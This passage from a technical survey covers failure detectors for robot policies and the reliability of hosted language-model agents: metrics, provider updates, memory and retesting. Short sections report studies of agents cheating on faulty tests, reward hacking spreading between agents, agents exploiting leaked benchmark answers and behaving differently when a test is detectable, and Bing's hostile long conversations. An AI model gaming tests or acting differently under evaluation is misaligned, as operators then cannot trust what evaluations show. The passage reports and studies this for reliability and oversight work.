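Other detectors use more of the network's internal activity, as probes for language models do. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on this activity from both successful and failed runs. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It measures how far the last layer's activity is from its activity on the training data, and combines this distance with a check on consistency over time. *VLA-Scope* (2026) combines internal activity with features of the actions in a simple formula that shows how much each contributes.

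### Detection rates and false alarms

The table gives results from the main experiments. Agia first published the Sentinel results in 2024. The box-closing row covers scenes unlike the training data.

| Detector | Task | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Closing a box (simulated) | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Consistency | Pushing a chair (real) | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
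| GPT-4o watching video | Pushing a chair (real) | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Both (Sentinel) | Pushing a chair (real) | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |
| Novelty and entropy | Average of five tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the longest run |

In the box-closing task, detectors that compared images with familiar ones raised a false alarm on every successful run in an unfamiliar scene. The consistency score raised far fewer false alarms on those runs, but in tests where most failures involved consistent but wrong actions, it detected only 44% of them. Adding the vision-language model raised detection to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The chair results come from ten successes and ten failures, so detecting all ten failures is compatible with missing up to 26% in the long run.

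*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation for the best settings of its scores. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that cause no alarm, so random guessing gets 50%.

The type of threshold makes a large difference. Römer and colleagues compared three, averaging over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

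| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from run maxima | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varies over time, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate percentile at each time | 91% | 35% | 30% |

Only the thresholds calibrated on whole runs have a conformal guarantee, and even their false-alarm rate was more than twice the average target of 5.5%. Römer and colleagues deliberately changed things such as block sizes and the chair's starting position, so the new runs didn't resemble the calibration runs. They also reused the calibration runs to train the novelty score, which violates the guarantee's assumptions. Their best overall result used the separate percentiles, which have no guarantee for a whole run.

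New tasks violate the condition more severely. *FailureSpot* (2026) calibrates on successful runs of three tasks and tests on seven others. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a detector modelled on *SAFE*. With a 5% target, it raised false alarms in 26.5% of successful runs on tasks held out from its training. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tries to predict the type of failure. On a real robot, its predictions were right 54% to 57% of the time for familiar tasks but only 13% to 22% for new ones, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

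### Comparing detectors with a clock

Some of these detection rates may reflect the length of a run more than the robot's behavior. In many tests, a successful run stops as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues to a time limit. Suppose successes take 10 to 30 seconds and failures run for 60. An alarm that goes off after 31 seconds would detect every failure and cause no false alarms, without using any information about the robot.

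In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated such a clock in the same way as published detectors. It matched or beat the balanced accuracy of Römer and colleagues' method on four of their five tasks. On one, pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 97% and the detector 71%. On the real chair task, the clock scored 90%, compared with at most 85% for the consistency score and 95% for GPT-4o. To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues ran 816 new simulated episodes. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50% when every run had the same length and 96.5% when successful runs stopped early.

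A clock raises its alarm late, though, and it was never significantly better than the detector on a measure that rewards early detection. To test how much early warning the detector gave, Li and colleagues looked only at runs still in progress after a quarter of the maximum time. The detector's balanced accuracy was between 53% and 67% on the four tasks with enough such runs, and the clock's was 50% by definition. This suggests that the detector gives some early warning, but much less than its full-run accuracy implies.

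Average alarm times can mislead in the other direction. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* warns that a detector can get an excellent detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run. A good detection time also doesn't show that the alarm came early enough to prevent the failure. Agia says that Sentinel is meant to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them.

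### What happens after the alarm

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured whether an alarm would come in time to be useful. They saved the state of a simulated robot at regular intervals, then restarted it many times from each saved state to see whether it could still succeed. The robot could either carry on or first perform a scripted recovery, in which it paused, released what it was holding if necessary, and moved its arm away.

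For one policy, 34 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which at least one of these options had an estimated success rate of 50% or more. The last such point in those runs came at a median of step 64 out of 220. A simple monitor that tracked how long the arm had barely moved detected 88% of the failures, but on average not until step 133. The recovery script didn't always help. With a deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failures were recoverable by carrying on, but only 41 by running the script.

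Stopping a doomed run can still save time, but false alarms waste it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assume that resetting the robot costs as much as ten typical successful runs. The policy failed 13.7% of the time, which is 0.159 failures per success. Stopping a failed run immediately saves 0.227 resets' worth of time, while a false alarm costs up to about 1.30, for the reset and another attempt. Even a perfect detector would therefore break even at a false-alarm rate of

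0.159 × 0.227 ÷ 1.30 = 2.8%

For the two main policies, the break-even false-alarm rate for a perfect detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%. The simple monitor, which detected failures late, had a break-even rate of 1.0% but an actual false-alarm rate of 7.25%. None of the monitors reliably saved time on these two policies, although one sometimes saved time on weaker policies that failed more often.

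These figures exclude damage. If every failure that runs its course also does damage equivalent to one reset, and an immediate stop prevents that damage, the break-even rate in the example rises to about 13%. A laboratory that handles dangerous chemicals could reasonably accept an even higher rate of false alarms.

The right response to an alarm also depends on the machine. A robot arm can often stop safely, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so it needs a fallback that works in the conditions that caused the alarm. The fallback in the General Atomics demonstration relied on the uncertainty estimates to find a way out of those conditions, so it could fail if the estimates were inaccurate there.

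An alarm must also come soon enough to be useful. *RoboMonitor* (2026) takes about 0.2 seconds to assess each set of observations, while the monitor in *Recova* (2026) takes a median of 4.5 seconds to determine whether to intervene. An arm moving at 20 cm per second travels 4 cm during the first delay and 90 cm during the second. The slower monitor could still detect a stuck robot, but it would be too late to prevent most collisions.

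Alarms can work well when they trigger a suitable response. In a real packing task, *RoboMonitor* detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them using preset routines. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials with no false alarms. In *Recova*, a person finishes the task if the robot's own recovery fails.

That person has to be free to respond. Suppose one operator supervises ten robots that each make 60 runs an hour, and 2% of the runs fail. If the alarm detects 90% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator gets about 40 alarms an hour, of which about 11 are real. With a 35% false-alarm rate, the operator gets about 217 an hour, and 95% of them are false. Nobody could check that many carefully, and an operator who starts to ignore alarms will miss the real ones.

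Where failures do little harm, the operator can first record the alarms for a few hundred runs without acting on them. The operator can then see the false-alarm rate under actual conditions, how much time each real alarm would have left to intervene, and whether a simple time limit would have worked as well.

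## Language model agents whose behaviour changes after testing

A few hundred recorded runs predict later ones only if the system keeps following the same rule. This assumption is safer for a robot policy with frozen parameters than for a language model agent. Such an agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. It often runs on a provider's servers, and the provider can change the model or the software around it at any time. The agent's behaviour may also change because it remembers earlier tasks or reads messages from other agents.

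In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University applied twelve metrics to agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026 (the preprint covered 14). They use "reliability" to mean a profile of behaviour rather than the probability of success. They think that probability isn't yet well defined for agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks an agent will meet, or what conditions it will operate under.

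### Twelve metrics on two benchmarks

The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

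Each agent did every task five times under the same conditions, then again with reworded instructions, different data formats and artificial tool faults. After finishing a task, it rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the newest results. Each score is averaged over both benchmarks and runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

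| Metric | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often | 0.77–0.90 |
| Action order | Whether runs take actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Resource consistency | Whether runs use similar time, money and computation | 0.68–0.81 |
| Fault robustness | Accuracy with tool faults ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
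| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed data formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Calibration | 1 − calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | How well confidence ranks successes above failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Brier metric | 1 − Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
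| Harm severity | 1 − average severity, where the agent broke a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, this is 1 if all or none succeed, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. *New Paper*, a summary of the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported outcome consistency ranging from 30% to 75%. The formula at that time gave 0 to every task on which the five runs didn't all agree, so those percentages are the shares of tasks with five matching outcomes.

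The overall score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare but serious harm. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, while the overall score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over two years in which capability improved rapidly.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

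Princeton University reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker, at 80%, has a discrimination of 0.54, which is barely better than chance and tied for the lowest. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the three most accurate agents have an average discrimination of 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the other twelve.

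An agent that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.75 on the Brier metric. Nine of the 15 agents score lower, so an operator would get better probabilities by assuming 50% every time than by using those agents' estimates.

Better calibration on these two benchmarks doesn't guarantee it elsewhere. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on the twelve metrics, asked five OpenAI models to reproduce results from scientific papers by running the papers' code. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of only 32.1%. Their confidence varied with the number of error messages they encountered, which was unrelated to success. None of the five appeared to rank successes above failures by confidence better than chance, but each agent had only about 14 failures across five runs of 39 tasks.

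### Objections to the metrics

The overall score has a narrow range partly because an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, this old Anthropic model succeeds in only 20.5% of its τ-bench runs but scores 0.76 for outcome consistency, 0.98 for robustness and 0.70 overall. Rabanser and colleagues want people to read the metrics alongside accuracy, and argue that an agent that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. That is true if the operator can recognise those tasks in advance, but for a new kind of task, consistent failure doesn't help until someone has seen the agent fail on it.

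The Brier metric depends on accuracy, although the study describes its metrics as independent of it. An agent that states its average success rate as its confidence on every task, without distinguishing the tasks it will fail, scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.91 if it succeeds 90% of the time. Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. Nadgir and colleagues found that more accurate agents were more consistent, as expected when success rates are near 100%. But Rabanser and colleagues often found smaller models at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

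Robustness depends on how severe the disturbances are. In the outline of the fault test, 20% of tool calls run into a fault, but the software retries up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error to the agent. Agents therefore receive an error in 2.1% of their calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), which may explain why most of them score close to 1.

The changes to data formats were of medium strength on the study's own scale, and included renamed data fields and a different date format. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, made larger changes, including renaming functions throughout a program's source code and moving part of the task description to a separate issue tracker. They found that agents that coped well with reworded instructions were brittle when the task's structure changed, whereas the Princeton study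 found rewording to be the bigger problem. The two results are compatible if structural changes cause trouble only when they are fairly large.

Some apparent unreliability comes from faulty tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a task that an agent fails in every trial as possibly broken before blaming the agent. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 flawed τ-bench tasks, calibration improved, because correct answers that the test had marked wrong no longer looked like overconfidence. Consistency did not reliably improve, so faulty tests don't explain the inconsistency. With only 26 tasks left, however, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Pan and colleagues also warn that agent rankings can change with the sample of tasks, the judge and the software that runs the test.

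A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at 100% accuracy but say that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks. They also concede that although reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, it isn't necessarily improving slowly. If the current trend continued in a straight line, scores would be perfect in about three years. They expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though nobody has tested that yet.

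### Success eight times running

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how often it will succeed on every repeat of a task. If runs of a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ. The repeated-success rate is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. The table compares three agents that each succeed in 90% of runs.

| | 90% on every task | Certain on half, 80% on half | Certain on 90%, never on 10% |
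|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 43% | 58% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1 |

The third agent is better for a company that handles the same request every day, provided the company can send the 10% of tasks the agent can't do to a person. The first agent is better for someone who can check each attempt and try again. If a user has eight different tasks drawn at random, each agent has a 43% chance of completing all of them.

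Without further assumptions, an unbiased estimate of p⁸, in the second row, requires at least eight runs of each task, so the Princeton study's five runs are too few.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) shows how much the second and third rows can differ. When it caused up to 60% of tool calls to fail or respond slowly, the share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three runs hardly changed, but the share they solved in all three dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.6 coped best, solving 56.5% of tasks in all three runs and 77% in at least one at the highest fault rate.

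### A fixed policy can give different results

An agent's results can vary between runs without violating the fixed-policy assumption, because a language model can draw tokens at random by a rule that doesn't change. Repeated runs can then be used to estimate the probability of each result. One run per task is not enough, but the usual formulas for independent trials still apply.

Agents can give different results even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model always choose its most likely token. Computers round off after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In a hosted model, the order of additions can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one the model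 chooses, and everything the agent does afterwards may differ.

This is a small violation of the assumption, because the policy now depends on server traffic that the tester can't see. The size of the violation is hard to estimate from the tracker. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so the results also reflect ordinary random sampling.

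### Changes to a hosted agent

Providers sometimes replace the model itself, which changes the policy, and the new model isn't necessarily better in every respect. Princeton University found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable by the university's overall score.

An agent can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 to its coding agent, Claude Code:

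- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It announced this in the product and reversed it on 7 April after complaints.
- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion then happened at every turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
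- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. The models' parameters had not changed, but in Claude Code they were getting different settings, instructions and histories. To someone studying the model, this was a change in inputs, but Claude Code users controlled none of those inputs, so for them the policy had changed. A forecast for a product should therefore treat everything the provider controls as part of the system.

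Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The deletion bug, for example, appeared only in sessions that someone had left for an hour and then resumed. A test that starts every task in a fresh session would never trigger it, however many tasks it contained.

### Memory, other agents and signs of a test

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour after testing. An agent with frozen parameters may handle a request differently on Friday because its input now includes notes it saved on Monday. Testers can deal with this by treating the contents of the memory and the length of the conversation as part of the input, and by testing the agent at several lengths. Developers can instead restrict the inputs. In 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it became hostile or declared its love for users in long ones. This kept the inputs closer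 to those Microsoft could test.

Other agents can change the inputs more drastically. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems, some with faulty or contradictory tests, and measured how often they cheated to pass. Some agents saw only the problem. Others also saw a working cheat, either with no source or presented as a teammate's accepted submission. In a second experiment, teams of 4 and 16 agents worked on 17 problems over three rounds. After each round, a shared record showed whose submissions the system had accepted or rejected. Vaid presents the results as causal evidence that cheating spreads between agents.

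In the first experiment, the researchers chose which agents saw a cheat, so dishonest agents seeking out cheats can't explain a difference between the groups. That explanation is harder to rule out in real incidents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board, and notes that these agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

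Suppose an agent cheats on 2% of tasks when working alone and on 50% after seeing an accepted cheat. If one task in ten comes with such an example, the agent cheats on about 7% of tasks, over three times the rate measured in a solo test. Each new cheat can become an example for other agents, so the share of tasks with examples can keep growing. A test of 16 connected agents is less informative than 16 separate trials, because one early cheat can cause many others.

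A model may also behave differently when something in the input shows that it is taking a test. The best evidence comes from Princeton University's audit of its own GAIA setup. Folder names revealed the benchmark, and agents often went straight to a website that hosted its answers. The answers were also in a file the agents could open. The researchers have since closed these loopholes.

The audit shows that agents can exploit a familiar test, which inflates their accuracy. It doesn't show whether they follow rules more carefully during tests than in use, because it didn't compare the two. An operator could check by running the same tasks with and without clues that occur only in tests. Importance weighting can't correct the problem if every test contains such a clue.

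| Cause of different behaviour | What changes | Does keeping the same model version help? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nothing, since the rule itself is random | No, but repeated runs can measure it |
| Server traffic | Rounding inside the model | No |
| A new model under the same name | The model | Yes |
| A new instruction or bug in the product | The software around the model | No |
| Memory or a long conversation | The inputs | No |
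| Other agents | The inputs | No |
| Signs of a test | The inputs | No |

### Uncertainty over a whole task

Uncertainty in a single answer is easier to estimate than uncertainty over a task of many steps, because an early mistake changes what the agent sees later. Suppose an agent books a flight in ten steps. It is 60% sure which of two dates the customer meant, and 99% sure of each of the other nine steps. Its average confidence is 95%, but if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps being right, the chance that the whole booking is right is 0.6 × 0.99⁹, or about 55%.

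The mistake doesn't show up in the later steps, because a seat on the wrong day is as easy to pay for as one on the right day. For the same reason, an agent that reviews its work at the end may report high confidence.

Asking the customer which date they meant would settle the matter, which more computation would not, and would raise the chance of a correct booking to 91%. If a wrong booking costs $200, the question saves about $73 on average, which far outweighs the trouble of answering it. If the agent were already 99% certain of the date, the question would save less than $2, and a customer who is questioned at every step will stop using the agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies ambiguous instructions separately from random variation and from differences in the agent's plans. Any of these could make repeated runs disagree, but asking the user helps only with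 ambiguity.

Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent how confident it was only after it had finished. They argue that this is the only method available to ordinary users of hosted models. The answer comes too late to prevent an action the agent has already taken, such as paying out a refund. They suggest looking for warning signs during the task, such as a change in how often the agent uses its tools, but haven't tested any.

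Another option is to run the task several times in a sandbox and compare the actions. A standard measure is edit distance, the number of actions one must insert, delete or replace to turn one run into another. Raj and colleagues give more weight to differences near the end, because some variation is normal while an agent is still gathering information. This comparison would miss the mistake in the flight example if the record listed only types of action, because two runs that book different dates could both be recorded as "search, choose, pay". Comparing the first irreversible action in full, including the date and price, would catch the mistake.

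### Keeping a forecast up to date

Pinning, or staying with one fixed version of a model, is worth doing where a provider allows it, but it deals with only one of the seven causes in the table. An operator can also fix the instructions, the tools and the version of the surrounding software, until the provider withdraws one of them.

Repeated tests can reveal other changes, but small ones take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 independent runs before the change and 2,900 after it. Detecting a drop to 70% takes about 290 runs before and 290 after.

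Using the same tasks before and after an update reduces the number needed to detect a change, because the tester can ignore tasks where the result stayed the same. Suppose an agent consistently solved 80 of 100 tasks before an update and 71 after it, having lost 12 and gained 3. If the update had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur 3.5% of the time. A tester who runs this check daily and reacts to anything below 5% would still get about 18 false alarms a year.

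Changes in behaviour can show up before changes in success. Raj and colleagues compare the sequences of actions in two sets of runs:

difference = (average similarity within the first set) + (average similarity within the second set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Similarity between runs has been used to compare original and altered tasks, but an operator could also use it to compare an agent's runs before and after an update. If runs within each set have an average similarity of 0.8 and runs from different sets only 0.5, the difference between the sets is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the agent's behaviour hasn't changed, the difference should be close to 0, however much individual runs vary. Raj and colleagues found such measures far more sensitive than success rates. The measures don't show whether a change is an improvement, so a large difference is a reason to measure success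 again.

Continuous monitoring covers conditions nobody thought to test, such as sessions left idle for an hour, but it requires someone to check a random sample of real tasks. For an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, they must check about 150 tasks, which takes three days at 50 tasks a day. For Claude Code, the first warning came from user complaints, but Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the agent's standing instructions and to introduce risky changes gradually.

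Operators can also give each forecast an expiry date. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends testing again at regular intervals because providers often update their models. If harmful changes arrive at random, once every 100 days on average, the chance that a forecast still holds after t days is e^(−t/100), which is 90% after 10 days and 74% after 30. Claude Code had three harmful changes in about six weeks, but Anthropic wrote about that period because it had gone badly, so the usual rate is probably lower. A known change should end the forecast immediately. The same applies to conformal alarm thresholds and to forecasts for models trained to be forecastable.

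Short expiry dates require a lot of repeated testing where failures have to be very rare. The same response estimates that autonomous work in areas such as critical infrastructure will need success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating those rates takes between 3,000 and 300,000 runs without a failure, and an operator whose forecasts expire after ten days would have to repeat the runs that often. It will often take less work to limit the damage a failure can do, for example by having a person approve each refund or by making sure someone can undo the agent's actions.
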